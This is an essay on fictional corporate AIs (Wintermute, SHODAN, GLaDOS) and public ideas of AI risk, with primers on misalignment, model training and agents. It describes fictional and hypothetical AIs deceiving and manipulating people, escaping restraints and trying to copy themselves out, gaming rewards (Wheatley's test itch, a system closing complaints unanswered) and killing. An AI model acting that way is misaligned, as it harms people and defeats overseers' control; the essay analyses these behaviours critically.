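# Fictional corporate AIs (Wintermute, SHODAN, GLaDOS) and public expectations of AI risk

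## Who are these characters, and what does it mean to call an AI misaligned?

Wintermute, SHODAN and GLaDOS are fictional AIs, one from a novel and two from video games. Each belongs to a company or a rich family and escapes its owner's control. People often mention characters like these when they talk about the dangers of real AI, which raises the question of whether such stories have changed what the public and governments expect of AI, or even how AI systems behave.

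Wintermute is an AI in *Neuromancer*, William Gibson's first novel, published in 1984. It belongs to the Tessier-Ashpools, a reclusive business dynasty living in orbit. Wintermute manipulates a crew of criminals into helping it merge illegally with a second AI.

SHODAN, short for Sentient Hyper-Optimized Data Access Network, is the villain of *System Shock*, a 1994 game by LookingGlass Technologies. It runs a space station for the TriOptimum Corporation and turns against the crew after a hacker working for one of the company's executives removes its ethical constraints.

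GLaDOS (Genetic Lifeform and Disk Operating System) comes from *Portal*, a 2007 puzzle game by Valve. It manages the laboratories of the firm Aperture Science, where it puts the player's character through increasingly dangerous tests.

Wintermute, SHODAN and GLaDOS are far less well known than HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Skynet, the defence network that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels. Surveys about AI in fiction usually cover HAL and Skynet, so much of the evidence on fiction's influence concerns those two and applies only partly to the other three. All five machines turn against people, but HAL flies on a government space mission and Skynet controls American nuclear weapons. Findings about them are therefore relevant to fear of machines but hardly at all to distrust of the companies that own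 them.

### What misalignment means

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its makers or users did not intend and would reject. Both conditions must hold. A missile that hits its target is not misaligned, however much harm it does, because its makers intended it to hit the target. A chess program that finds a winning move its programmers never foresaw is not misaligned either, because they would welcome the move. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious, for example if it deletes a firm's records because that was the quickest way to free up disk space.

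Stories about dangerous machines tend to confuse three different situations. In the first, the AI has the wrong goal. For example, a company rewards a system for closing customer complaints, and the system learns to close them unanswered, which nobody wanted. In the second, the AI has lost its safeguards because somebody has switched off or bypassed the restrictions that kept its behaviour acceptable. The third is misuse, where the owner directs a working system against a victim and the system obeys. A misused AI may be perfectly aligned with its owner, whose orders are the problem.

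These problems need different remedies. Better training and testing might catch a wrong goal. Keeping safeguards in place is closer to ordinary security work, which means controlling who has access and who can change what. Neither approach helps much against misuse by an owner, which is a matter for laws, regulators and courts.

Real cases can combine these situations, and *System Shock* combines all of them. The executive who wants SHODAN's constraints gone plans to steal a virus and sell it as a weapon, which is misuse. The hacker removes the safeguards. SHODAN then pursues aims of its own, which neither man asked for. If it had simply done what the executive told it, the story would have stayed one of misuse. Instead, it looks as though either the constraints had been holding back a bad goal or removing them created one. The distinction matters because, in the first case, SHODAN was never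 safe.

Wintermute is hard to classify under this definition. The family that owns it planned its merger with the other AI and had the drive to merge built in. Whether Wintermute is misaligned therefore depends on whether we count the intentions of the people who designed it, the relatives who own it now, or the authorities who outlawed such a merger. The phrase "makers or users" is good enough for most purposes, but makers, owners, users and the public can want different things.

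### How developers make a language model, and what an agent is

The AI systems most people now meet are language models, which developers make in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The developer's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then calculates a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be many billions, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty.

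Pretraining consists entirely of guessing what comes next in a text, repeated an enormous number of times. To guess well, a model has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal about how people and characters behave. Because the training text includes fiction, a pretrained model can continue a recipe, a legal brief or the speech of a computer that has decided to kill its crew.

A pretrained model continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions, so it is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant with a particular character and rules. Typically, developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Then the model produces its own answers, which are graded by people, other models or automatic checks, and developers adjust its internal numbers to make highly graded answers more likely. Much of a model's tendency to decline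 dangerous requests comes from this stage, though companies often add separate filters that check inputs and outputs.

Developers choose the texts, examples and grading used to train a model, and the model's tendencies come from the adjustments made during training. No programmer writes its goals as lines of code. Developers can state quite precisely what they were trying to produce, but they still have to run tests to find out what tendencies the model has.

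An agent is a model that a developer has set up to take actions as well as answer questions. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as searching the web, running commands on a computer or sending email. The model writes out which tool to use and how, and the program carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model as new text. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. An agent can use exactly the same model as a chatbot, but its output can have effects outside the conversation. For example, an agent with access to a mail account may send a threatening email that a chatbot could only write.

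### Cultural models, and three claims about influence

A cultural model is a shared picture that people use to make sense of new cases. The relevant one here is the picture of a dangerous AI as a machine with a calm voice and a hidden plan that does not want to be turned off. Someone who reads that an AI system threatened an engineer during a test knows almost nothing about what happened inside the software, and uses this picture to fill in the rest. People can do this without believing in the picture very firmly or having seen the film it came from, since cultural models also spread through jokes, headlines and conversation.

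The claim that science fiction has shaped attitudes to AI can mean quite different things. The weakest version is that people refer to a story, which a researcher can establish by counting references in newspapers, speeches or survey answers. But a count does not show why people made those references. A politician who already distrusts technology companies may mention Skynet because everyone in the room will recognise it, and would hold the same view if the Terminator films did not exist.

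The claim that the story changed what people believe is stronger. Comparing fans with everyone else can't establish it, because people who enjoy stories about murderous computers may already have been more worried (or more enthusiastic) about AI. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to see a story or not, then ask both groups the same questions, preferably again some weeks later. Surveys that follow the same people over time are the next best evidence.

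The strongest claim is that changed beliefs altered a decision, such as a law, a budget or a company's choice of what to build. Supporting it requires evidence about the particular decision, such as records, drafts and testimony from the people involved, and some reason to think the decision would have been different without the story. Beliefs can change a good deal without affecting any decision. The stronger claims don't always depend on the weaker ones, though, because a story might change people's minds without anyone mentioning it.

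A resemblance between two works does not always mean that one influenced the other. SHODAN and GLaDOS both remind critics of HAL. HAL did influence SHODAN, since Greg LoPiccolo, who designed the sound for *System Shock*, modeled SHODAN's breakdown on HAL's failing voice. But Kim Swift, who led the *Portal* project, called any similarity between her game and *2001* coincidental. Gibson rejects the idea that his novel had much effect on the people who built real technology, and thinks they found their ideas in the same place he found his. Creators can be wrong about influence, but when a story and a later belief look alike, both may have come from a common source.

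### How many people the stories have reached

Sales of the three works differ widely. These figures give some idea of how many people each story could have influenced directly, but they cannot establish whether it did.

*Neuromancer* came out as a cheap paperback with little publicity and spread by word of mouth. It is the only novel to win the Hugo, Nebula and Philip K. Dick awards, three of the main prizes in American science fiction. By 2004 it had sold more than a million copies in English, and publishers had released many translations. Adaptations so far have been modest: a 1988 computer game loosely based on the novel, a 1989 graphic novel that stopped after two chapters, and a two-part BBC radio play in 2002. Several attempts at a film failed.

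Wintermute may soon reach a much larger audience. Apple ordered a ten-episode television series of *Neuromancer* in 2024, and its makers unveiled a trailer at Comic-Con in July 2026, as Murphy reported in *'Neuromancer' Trailer* (2026). The series will be released on 22 January 2027, according to MacDonald's *Here's our first look at Apple TV's Neuromancer adaptation* (2026). As of December 2026, people know Wintermute mainly from reading, and any effect the series has on public opinion is still to come.

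Critics praised *System Shock* and later designers borrowed from it, but it sold only a little over 170,000 copies and its studio lost money on it. A sequel followed in 1999. In 2016, about 21,600 people pledged more than $1.35 million on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter for a remake, which Nightdive Studios released for Windows in 2023 and for PlayStation and Xbox consoles in 2024. A version for Nintendo's Switch consoles came out on 18 December 2025 (Nightdive Studios, 2025), and a virtual-reality version is in development.

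Sales estimates for the remake come from outside trackers and leave out consoles. GameSensor's *System Shock* gives about 300,000 copies on Steam, and SteamData.AI's sales page, *System Shock*, gives about 269,000. The figures are close enough to suggest that Steam sales are in the hundreds of thousands.

*Portal* reached a much larger audience. Valve first sold it in 2007 as a short extra in *The Orange Box*, a bundle built around its popular *Half-Life 2*. By 2011 it had sold more than four million copies, counting only boxed versions and Xbox downloads. Valve gave the game away on Steam in May 2010, and people downloaded over 1.5 million copies in the first week. The sequel, *Portal 2*, appeared in 2011.

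Better player counts for Steam games exist because of a mistake in Steam's data feed. Steam publishes the share of a game's players who have earned each "achievement", a badge for reaching some point in the game. In 2018 the feed gave these shares to so many decimal places that outsiders could work out the number of players. For instance, a share of 0.142857... is one seventh, so the total is probably a multiple of seven. With enough achievements, only one plausible total remains. Game Informer's *Valve API Briefly Leaks Player Counts For Over 10,000 Steam Games* (2018) called the results extremely accurate, though they covered only games with achievements, about 13,000 of the 23,000 then on Steam.

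*Portal 2* had 13,062,700 players in that data, according to the forum post *Big Steam Player Count Leak*, which copied the list from the news site Ars Technica. The technology site Techgage worked out from the same list that *Half-Life 2* had peaked at 8.8 million players and that the first *Portal* had 12% more, or nearly 10 million. These counts include people who got the game free. GameSensor's *Portal 2* gives a more recent estimate of 16.7 million copies on Steam by mid-2026, about 56 times the same tracker's estimate for the *System Shock* remake. Any error in the tracker's method probably affects both games, so the ratio may be more trustworthy than either number.

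*Portal* was also named Game of the Year at the Game Developers Choice Awards in 2008, and *Portal 2* won the British Academy's award for best game in 2012. GLaDOS won several awards for best new character. The character also became known in ways that sales figures don't measure, through the closing song "Still Alive" and through "the cake is a lie", a line of graffiti in the game that became a running joke on the internet. Valve and the director J. J. Abrams announced plans for a film in 2013, but it has not yet been made.

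These audiences are still small compared with a whole population. *Portal 2* had 13 million players on Steam in 2018. If all of them had been American adults, they would have made up about one in twenty of the country's adults, or about fifty people in a typical survey of a thousand, but they were spread across the world. Counting console players would raise the number somewhat, but an opinion poll will still include few people who have played *Portal* and hardly any who have played *System Shock*.

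## What goes wrong in the stories of Wintermute, SHODAN and GLaDOS?

In all three stories, somebody builds an AI for a purpose and restrains it, and somebody later removes the restraint. The trouble does not always start with the machine, though people who know these characters only from jokes and headlines might suppose that each one simply turned evil.

### Wintermute follows a dead founder's plan

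The Tessier-Ashpools own two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer. Wintermute plans and makes decisions, while Neuromancer handles personality and can keep a copy of a dead person's mind running. Marie-France Tessier, who founded the dynasty with her husband Ashpool, wanted the family to live in partnership with its AIs and leave its business decisions to them. The novel suggests that she built the drive to merge with Neuromancer into Wintermute. Ashpool could not accept the future she wanted and killed her. By the time the story begins, the family spends most of its time frozen in Villa Straylight, its home in orbit, and only Wintermute is still trying to make the merger happen.

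The law forbids Wintermute, like every AI in the novel, to make itself more intelligent. An international body in Geneva, the Turing Registry, enforces the ban. AIs have some legal standing, and Wintermute holds limited Swiss citizenship, but Tessier-Ashpool owns its hardware and software. The Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's mind, says the Registry would wipe an AI the instant it started working out how to make itself smarter, and that every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". Helping an AI improve itself is also a crime. When Turing agents arrest Case, the novel's hacker protagonist, they accuse him of conspiring to augment an AI.

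The two machines' design also makes it hard for them to join. Software defences protect Neuromancer, and someone must first say a password at a terminal in the villa. Wintermute says it cannot know the password, so however clever it is, it needs a person who knows the word and will say it.

Wintermute gets around these obstacles by manipulating people. It starts with Willis Corto, a colonel who broke down after his government sent him on a raid that it expected to fail. Wintermute builds a new personality, Armitage, over what remains of Corto's and uses Armitage to hire a crew. Case joins to get his nervous system repaired. An employer he stole from damaged it, so he can no longer connect to cyberspace, the virtual world where hackers work. Armitage pays for the repair but also has a slow poison planted in Case's body, which he promises to neutralize when the job is done. A mercenary named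 Molly does the fighting, and Peter Riviera, a psychopath who can project illusions, goes ahead to charm 3Jane, the only member of the family awake in the villa.

Wintermute also kills the Turing agents who arrest Case, by turning machines on them in Freeside, the orbital resort that contains the villa. When the Armitage personality collapses and Corto resurfaces, Wintermute kills him by jamming open the hatch of his lifeboat. Riviera changes sides, but the rest of the crew reaches 3Jane. She says the password, partly because Case has won her over and partly because he and Molly press her to. Case steers a Chinese military virus through Neuromancer's defences, and the two AIs become one mind.

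The aftermath is quiet. The crew gets its money and Case gets rid of the poison. The merged mind tells him that it spans the whole computer network and has found a transmission from Alpha Centauri. When he asks whether it runs the world now, it answers that things aren't different.

It is hard to say whether Wintermute is misaligned, because so many parties disagree about the merger. Marie-France gave it the goal it pursues. Her husband rejected that goal, and their daughter 3Jane accepts it only at the end and under pressure. Even Neuromancer, the other half of the design, does not want to merge, and tries to stop Case by trapping him in a simulation with his murdered girlfriend. The Turing Registry objects most strongly, but it neither made Wintermute nor uses it. Wintermute's goal is probably best described as aligned with what its main designer wanted, and with what hardly anyone else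 wants.

Marie-France wanted a merger, but nothing in the novel suggests that she wanted Wintermute to kill police officers or rebuild a sick man as a tool to achieve it. She died without leaving instructions about methods. If she would have rejected those acts, Wintermute's behaviour is misaligned even though its goal is the one she intended.

The lack of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Case knows what the merged mind has become mainly because it tells him, and he cannot check what it says, so a reader reassured by the ending is trusting an AI that deceived people throughout the plot.

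### SHODAN loses its ethical constraints

SHODAN controls Citadel Station, which the company TriOptimum uses for research and mining. According to heise online, the introduction to the 1994 game shows a hacker trying to break into TriOptimum's network on 7 April 2072 to find information about the station. The company catches him. Edward Diego, who works for TriOptimum, offers him freedom from prosecution and a neural interface, an implant that links his brain to computers, if he shuts down SHODAN's ethics protocols.

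Accounts of the game agree that Diego ordered the hack and that the hacker, the player's character, carried it out, but they disagree about why. According to the games site Giant Bomb, Diego wanted to cover the trail of past misdeeds and take control of SHODAN. In other summaries, he meant to steal an experimental virus from the station and sell it as a weapon. These motives are compatible, since controlling the station's AI would let him hide old crimes and commit a new one. A further version, in which the hacker removes the constraints to speed up SHODAN's own work on the virus, fits less well because it makes the hack closer to an employer cutting corners to get results than to one man's crime.

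The 2023 remake turns the hacker's bargain into a threat. In its new introduction, according to *Edge* magazine's review, guards seize him as he tries to steal a neural implant, and on the station he is told to disable the AI's ethical restraints or die. This makes him less of an accomplice, although he still disables them.

After the hack, surgeons fit the implant and the hacker spends six months in a healing coma. When he wakes, SHODAN has taken over the station and turned its robots against the crew. Most of the crew are dead, and the virus or surgery has turned the others into mutants and cyborgs. Diego, who wanted control of the AI, is now a cyborg in its service.

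SHODAN wants to rule as a god. It first charges the station's mining laser to destroy Earth's major cities, but the hacker wrecks the laser by firing it into the station's own shields. SHODAN then prepares to release the virus on Earth, and he jettisons the chamber where the virus is growing. When SHODAN tries to copy itself into Earth's computer networks, he destroys the four antennas it needs for the transmission. Finally he sets the station to blow up, and SHODAN tries to escape by detaching the bridge, which holds its main computers. He gets aboard, enters cyberspace and destroys SHODAN there.

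SHODAN's plans fail one after another because it is confined to a station and needs particular equipment to get out. It can still win through a human mistake. If the player fires the laser before raising the shields, the laser hits Earth and SHODAN sends an email of thanks. The Cutting Room Floor's *Unused Messages*, a collection of text left over in the game's files, includes an alternative version in which SHODAN offers "My heartfelt thanks" for completing its plans early.

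In *System Shock 2*, SHODAN has survived in the chamber that the hacker jettisoned, so one of his own countermeasures saved it. The creatures it made there no longer obey it, which gives SHODAN an alignment problem of its own. It needs a human soldier's help to destroy them, and then betrays the soldier. According to Giant Bomb's *Edward Diego*, Earth's governments have responded to the Citadel disaster by uniting against TriOptimum and other giant corporations.

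The story never settles whether SHODAN already had a bad goal before the hack. In the spoken introduction to the 1994 game's CD version, SHODAN says that, with its constraints gone, it has re-examined its priorities and drawn new conclusions. That sounds as if it worked out new goals once nothing ruled them out. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* calls SHODAN insane, which would make the hack a kind of brain damage. Greg LoPiccolo's sound design supports this reading, since he added more and more glitches to the voice until SHODAN was, in his words, "completely out of her mind". The critic Kieron Gillen disagrees and thinks SHODAN acts deliberately, like a former slave determined never to be a victim again.

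In the remake's ending, the player restores SHODAN's ethical constraints instead of destroying it, and it becomes docile again. If that is how SHODAN works, its decent behaviour depended entirely on a component that one hacker could remove. Restoring the component repairs the damage but leaves the station as vulnerable as it was before Diego made his offer.

### GLaDOS kills with a conscience attached

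*Portal 2* gives GLaDOS a history that the first game lacked. In recordings transcribed in Martmists-GH's *Portal voice lines sorted by character*, Cave Johnson, the dying founder of Aperture Science, has his engineers looking for a way to store a human mind in a computer. If he dies before they can do it, he wants his assistant Caroline to run the company. He expects her to refuse, and tells the engineers to make her do it and put her in the computer. GLaDOS is the result, so the machine that hates its makers may contain a woman they forced into it.

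Before the events of *Portal*, GLaDOS attacked the staff by flooding the Center with a deadly neurotoxin. To make it stop, the scientists installed a morality core, a sphere attached to its body that was supposed to act as a conscience. GLaDOS describes the attack and the installation in the first game, which is transcribed in Portal Wiki's *GLaDOS voice lines (Portal)*.

Later material complicates this. In the official comic *Lab Rat*, the scientist Doug Rattmann doubts the core from the start because a person can always ignore a conscience. Portal Wiki's *Morality Core* says that events proved him right, since GLaDOS released neurotoxin with the core attached. BreezeWiki, a mirror of a fan encyclopedia, adds that in earlier trials GLaDOS tried to kill the technicians within a tenth of a trillionth of a second of being switched on. After getting the core, it claimed to have "lost all interest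 in killing" and to want only science. The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that GLaDOS attacked the staff before they installed the core, then falsely reassured them and attacked again.

The first game alone supports Rattmann, because GLaDOS still has the core when it tries to kill Chell, the test subject whom the player controls. It leads her through nineteen chambers with encouragement, warnings and promises of cake. After saying that it will not watch one chamber, it admits that this was "an outright fabrication", and later it falsely claims that it can no longer lie to her. Before the last test it tells her that "you will be baked, and then there will be cake". At the end of that test, the platform she is riding slides towards a fire pit. When she escapes, GLaDOS says that it was only pretending to murder her, and asks her to lie face down and wait for someone to take her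 to a party.

Chell goes looking for GLaDOS instead. During the final fight the morality core drops off, apparently by accident. GLaDOS says it has never seen the core before and tells Chell to leave it alone. Only after Chell burns the core in an incinerator does GLaDOS remember what it was for and start releasing the neurotoxin. GLaDOS then finds it can no longer switch off the gun turrets, since the core seems to have had other duties too.

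The morality core did less than its makers intended. It kept GLaDOS from using neurotoxin, at least for the time being, but left it free to kill test subjects by other means. Somebody who cared only about preventing another gas attack might have judged the core a success. Chell eventually wins by destroying the parts of GLaDOS that had given it reasons to spare her. When she burns a second core, GLaDOS tells her that it had let her live out of curiosity and that she has just destroyed that part of it.

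The fight tears the chamber apart and throws GLaDOS's wreckage up to the surface. The closing scene shows a real cake, so the game's most famous joke, "the cake is a lie", is not quite accurate, although GLaDOS had no intention of sharing it.

In *Portal 2*, GLaDOS returns to power, loses it and regains it with Chell's help. It then lets Chell go, saying that killing her is too much trouble, and deletes what remains of Caroline. GLaDOS remains dangerous, however. In the two-player campaign, which takes place later, it uses a pair of robots to find thousands of people in storage and kills them all within a week.

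### Wheatley and the itch to test

The morality core was one of several spheres that Aperture's scientists attached to GLaDOS. Another was Wheatley, an "Intelligence Dampening Sphere" whom *Portal 2* introduces as a friendly, talkative robot helping Chell to escape. The scientists hoped to make GLaDOS safer by making it less intelligent, so they built Wheatley to feed it a constant stream of bad ideas. According to the Valve Developer Community wiki, they specifically programmed him to be a moron. At some point they removed him from GLaDOS, and they later gave him the job of looking after people in storage.

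Halfway through *Portal 2*, Chell puts Wheatley in charge of the laboratory in GLaDOS's place. He goes bad in under ten seconds, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Professional weird little guy Wheatley distills everything I love about Portal 2*. He had planned to escape with Chell, but now he admires his enormous new body and refuses to let her leave.

Power going to Wheatley's head is part of the explanation, and the body he occupies is another. In the transcript by Martmists-GH, he complains that he has to test all the time or he gets "this ITCH", and guesses that it must be "hardwired into the system". He says nothing feels better than when somebody solves a test. GLaDOS later confirms that the body produces a rush of pleasure whenever a subject completes a test, and that the effect weakens with repetition.

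Aperture therefore attached the reward to the job, so whoever occupies the body gets it. The company presumably wanted a controller that would keep the tests running, but it got one that wants the pleasure of completed tests. Since making new tests is difficult, Wheatley suggests that Chell keep solving the same one while he watches, which would give him the pleasure but produce no knowledge. AI researchers would recognise this as reward seeking, which means acting to score well with whatever grades the system, whether or not that is what its users want.

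Wheatley's reward also doesn't cover anything else the laboratory needs. GLaDOS was crueller but far more capable, and it kept the building standing. Under Wheatley, the reactor heads for meltdown while he chases his fading pleasure. During the last fight he discovers a long list of vital maintenance tasks, remarks that he should have looked into it earlier, and types "DO THEM" into the computer, which doesn't work.

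This counts against the theory behind Wheatley's design, that a less intelligent AI is safer. His stupidity even protects him when GLaDOS tries to destroy him with a logical paradox, a traditional way of defeating computers in fiction. Asked whether the statement "this sentence is false" is true or false, he easily picks "true" and is unaffected.

It is less clear how much of GLaDOS's own conduct comes from the itch. *User:BEARD!/temp*, a copy of the game's script data that includes some draft lines, has GLaDOS looking forward to testing Chell for the rest of her life, which it puts at about sixty years. In the two-player story, GLaDOS complains that going back to old tests no longer satisfies it, and that tests on robots hardly count as science because robots can't die. A reward that weakens with use would explain some of this, but not why GLaDOS tried to kill the technicians the instant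 after they first switched it on, before anybody had completed a test. GLaDOS seems to have at least two faults, a hostility to people from the beginning and a craving that Aperture built into the body.

### Practical reasons for the villains

Much of what makes these characters frightening began as a solution to a problem in making the book or the game. William Gibson started *Neuromancer* without a firm outline or a known ending. He has described writing in "blind animal panic", convinced that the book would fail if he lost the reader's attention for a moment. An unseen employer whose motives emerge gradually suits a writer in that position. He also knew very little about computers, and later credited the novel's long life to that ignorance, because the things he invented have aged better than the few he knew about.

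*System Shock*'s designers wanted to get rid of conversations. In their earlier games, the player talked to other characters by choosing lines from a menu, which the team thought broke the illusion of being in a real place. They decided that the player would never meet another living person on the station and would piece the story together from emails and recordings, many of them left by the dead. The killing of the crew before the player wakes up looks like the story's main statement about AI, but it was also a convenient way to leave the player with no one to talk to.

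SHODAN stood for the game's designers. They thought of it as watching the player explore and interfering, much as the person running a game of *Dungeons & Dragons* does, so its constant surveillance partly reflects how game designers regard players. They wanted players to hate SHODAN for what it did to them personally. Doug Church, who directed the game, said the team had "stumbled into a nice villain", one that could hurt the player repeatedly without ending the game. The team considered letting SHODAN drain the player's experience points, and faking a crash after which it would seem to have taken over the player's real computer.

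Some of SHODAN's best-known features were nearly accidental. The writers at first avoided calling it "he" or "she", and it became female after the singer Terri Brosius recorded the voice for the CD version. Its most quoted line is "How can you hope to challenge a perfect, immortal machine?" According to The Cutting Room Floor, the original game used that recording only to test the sound card during installation. The team also wanted to let players choose between destroying SHODAN and restoring its constraints, but found the second option too hard to build, so for nearly thirty years players could only destroy it.

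The idea for GLaDOS came from text-to-speech software. While writing an earlier game, *Psychonauts*, Erik Wolpaw ran out of colleagues to read his draft dialogue aloud, so he used a text-to-speech program. People laughed at it more than he thought the lines deserved, and he decided to make use of that. *Portal* had been in development for about a year and consisted of puzzle rooms. Test players enjoyed them but asked what they were leading up to. The team had neither the time nor the staff to animate human characters. A week later, Wolpaw brought in some messages in a synthetic voice, meant only for the first room. Players grew attached to the voice, so the team extended it to the whole game, and the actor Ellen McLain learned to imitate the software.

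The neurotoxin has an equally ordinary origin. Earlier versions of the final fight, which used lasers, then rockets, then a chase, confused players or stopped them from listening to GLaDOS. The team settled on a gas that would kill Chell in six minutes. This kept the fight simple and meant that Wolpaw had to write only six minutes of dialogue.

When the morality core burns, GLaDOS's voice becomes lower and more seductive. Tampere University's *Analyzing the antagonist; how Portal's GLaDoS echoes patriarchal values* discusses an article that takes the change as a sign that women's sexuality needs to be contained. Wolpaw says the team had made the voice for the gun turrets, found that it didn't work there and liked it too much to throw away. The two accounts are compatible, since a reused recording can still carry a meaning that nobody planned. But Wolpaw's account makes it risky to infer what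 the developers believed about women, or about AI, from GLaDOS's voice.

Test players' reactions also led Valve to make Wheatley a villain. Valve first planned for GLaDOS to crush him in the opening chapter and remain the main enemy, while Chell went on to meet six other spheres. The players missed Wheatley and never got to know the other spheres, so Valve brought him back as the main enemy in the second half of the story.

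The stories can still be useful as thought experiments. Wheatley's itch illustrates a badly designed reward well, whatever the reason for his return to the plot. But the two games' most obvious shared features, an empty building and a single voice that sees everything, owe a good deal to small budgets and a dislike of dialogue menus, so they are poor evidence of what people in 1994 or 2007 expected AI to be like.

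### The three failures compared

In all three works, the protagonist removes the AI's last restraint. Case breaks through Neuromancer's defences under threat from poison in his blood, the hacker disables SHODAN's constraints to stay out of prison, and Chell burns GLaDOS's morality core because the game offers no other way forward. None of them understands the consequences, and in the two games it is the player who removes the restraint. The restraints fail for different reasons, as the table shows.

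| | Wintermute | SHODAN | GLaDOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | To merge with Neuromancer, as one of its founders intended | To run the station; after the hack, to rule as a god | To keep testing people, with a hostility to humans from the start |
| **Restraint** | The Turing Registry, Neuromancer's defences and a password that it cannot know | Ethical constraints in its software | A morality core, and other cores meant to steer or weaken it |
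| **Cause of failure** | The barriers depend on people, whom it can hire, deceive or threaten | A company executive has a hacker remove the constraints | The core blocks one way of killing and leaves others open; Chell later destroys it |
| **Method** | Manipulation through a hired crew, and several killings | Control of robots and doors, a laser, a virus and attempts to copy itself to Earth | False promises, deadly tests, turrets and neurotoxin |
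| **Outcome** | It succeeds, and no catastrophe follows that Case can see | The hacker destroys it in 1994, though part of it survives; in the 2023 remake he restores its constraints | Chell destroys it in *Portal*; in *Portal 2* it regains control and releases her |

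## Why does a company own the machine in these stories?

A story about a dangerous AI has to explain why anyone weakened its safeguards and why nobody outside stepped in. If a company owns the machine, the story has much less to explain, because readers already accept that businesses want money and keep secrets. Edward Diego's motives in *System Shock* can therefore be simple. He is an executive with something to sell or hide, and SHODAN's ethical constraints are in his way.

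Ownership also keeps outsiders away. Citadel Station, Villa Straylight and the Aperture laboratories are all private property, and two of them are in space. Police and inspectors can't simply walk in, and the owner can call whatever happens inside a trade secret. That makes it easier to believe GLaDOS could gas the staff without anyone coming to look.

A company also supplies victims who can't easily leave. In recordings in *Portal 2*, Aperture's founder welcomes astronauts, war heroes and Olympic athletes as test subjects in the 1950s. By the 1970s the company is paying homeless people sixty dollars each, and in the 1980s it makes testing compulsory for its own employees. GLaDOS continues a policy that humans began. Case, a contractor in *Neuromancer*, is in a similar position because his employer has poisoned him to keep him from quitting.

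The Tessier-Ashpools fit this pattern least well. Marie-France was not trying to make money when she gave Wintermute its drive to merge, and nobody in the family removes a safeguard to raise profits. Their business matters mostly because it makes them rich enough to live out of everyone's reach.

### Obedient machines and rebellious ones

Films showed company-owned AIs killing people before any of these three appeared. In Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979), the crew of a commercial towing ship discover that their employer wants a deadly creature brought home and considers them expendable. Their science officer, Ash, turns out to be an android who protects the creature and attacks a colleague after she finds out about the order. Ash does what the company wants throughout, so this is a case of an owner misusing an AI. An android that protected the crew would have had to disobey the company.

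In *RoboCop* (1987), Omni Consumer Products runs the police in a decaying Detroit and turns a murdered officer into a cyborg. His known directives tell him to serve the public and uphold the law. A secret directive shuts him down if he tries to arrest a senior executive of the company. This safeguard works as designed, but it protects the wrong people. The company also has a police robot, ED-209, which orders an employee to drop a gun during a boardroom demonstration, fails to register that he has dropped it, and shoots him. The executive behind the robot later says he had a guaranteed military sale and didn't care whether it worked.

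The film *Resident Evil* (2002) is harder to classify because its AI does something that the company's staff would certainly have rejected but the company itself might have approved. An employee of the Umbrella Corporation steals a virus from the company's underground laboratory and releases some of it to cover his escape. The Red Queen, the AI that runs the building, then seals the exits and kills everybody inside to stop the infection from reaching the surface.

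In *Ex Machina* (2014), one man represents almost the whole company. Nathan Bateman runs a search-engine firm and builds his AIs at a house that visitors can reach only by helicopter. Cave, Dihal and colleagues point out in *Who Makes AI?* (2023), a report on AI scientists in popular films, that this isolation lets him abuse both the machines and the employee he invites there. Bateman wants to know whether one of the AIs, Ava, can manipulate the employee into helping it escape. Ava succeeds, and Bateman dies as a result.

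Governments in these stories tend to have better intentions than companies, but their plans still go wrong. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles, hoping to take human error out of the decision to go to war. The government seals the machine inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart and threatens to launch missiles unless people obey. Its makers wanted peace, and their plan failed because they delegated too much, not because they were greedy.

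In *The Terminator*, the contractor Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet for the military. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Cyberdyne is secretly studying parts from the first film's destroyed robot. Even the standard example of a military AI is therefore a company's product, though few people who mention Skynet seem to have Cyberdyne in mind.

### *Neuromancer* and the 1980s

Critics often discuss *Neuromancer* in the context of the 1980s, when industries were restructuring, corporations were expanding across borders and governments were loosening regulation. Gibson has said that he wrote the novel and its sequels to reflect that decade, which supports the critics' reading.

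Pam Rosenthal wrote in 1991 that the novel reflected the "dilemmas of post-Fordist work and life", meaning life after the decline of steady factory jobs. Case fits this description because he moves from job to job without security, and when his damaged nerves stop him from hacking, he kills people for money. A later critic, Caroline Alphin, observes that a human life in the novel is worth whatever it is worth to an employer.

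The characters in Gibson's *Neuromancer* never threaten the big companies, which see freelance criminals as one more tool, so the book is not a protest. Tom Moylan argues that the novel captured the inequality of the 1980s but ended up reinforcing the order it described.

The Tessier-Ashpools look old-fashioned in the world of *Neuromancer*. Case reflects that the great multinationals have become something like immortal organisms. Killing a dozen executives would not destroy one, because others would move up to replace them. A family business, by contrast, depends on a family that can go mad or die out. Wintermute's owner is therefore unusual even within the novel, which makes Wintermute a doubtful guide to what Gibson thought of ordinary corporations.

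### How common is the pattern?

Two studies give some idea of how typical these characters are, though neither covered games. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with seven experts from Japan's association of science fiction writers to select 115 fictional AIs for *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. Of these, 93 came from novels, 12 from comics, seven from films and three from plays. All but eight were from Japan or the United States.

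The researchers scored each AI on features such as consciousness, human shape and connection to networks, then used a statistical method to group similar ones. The groups contained 46 human-like characters, 26 "buddies" such as intelligent vehicles, 25 "infrastructure" systems and 18 simple machines. HAL 9000 is a buddy. Wintermute and Skynet are in the infrastructure group, whose most common job is managing a facility. SHODAN and GLaDOS also do that job, so they would probably have been in this group if the study had included games.

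The sample has no infrastructure AIs from before 1970. Those it does have are mostly friendly, averaging 0.82 on a friendliness scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the human-like characters. A murderous AI that manages a building is therefore unusual for its type, at least in this sample.

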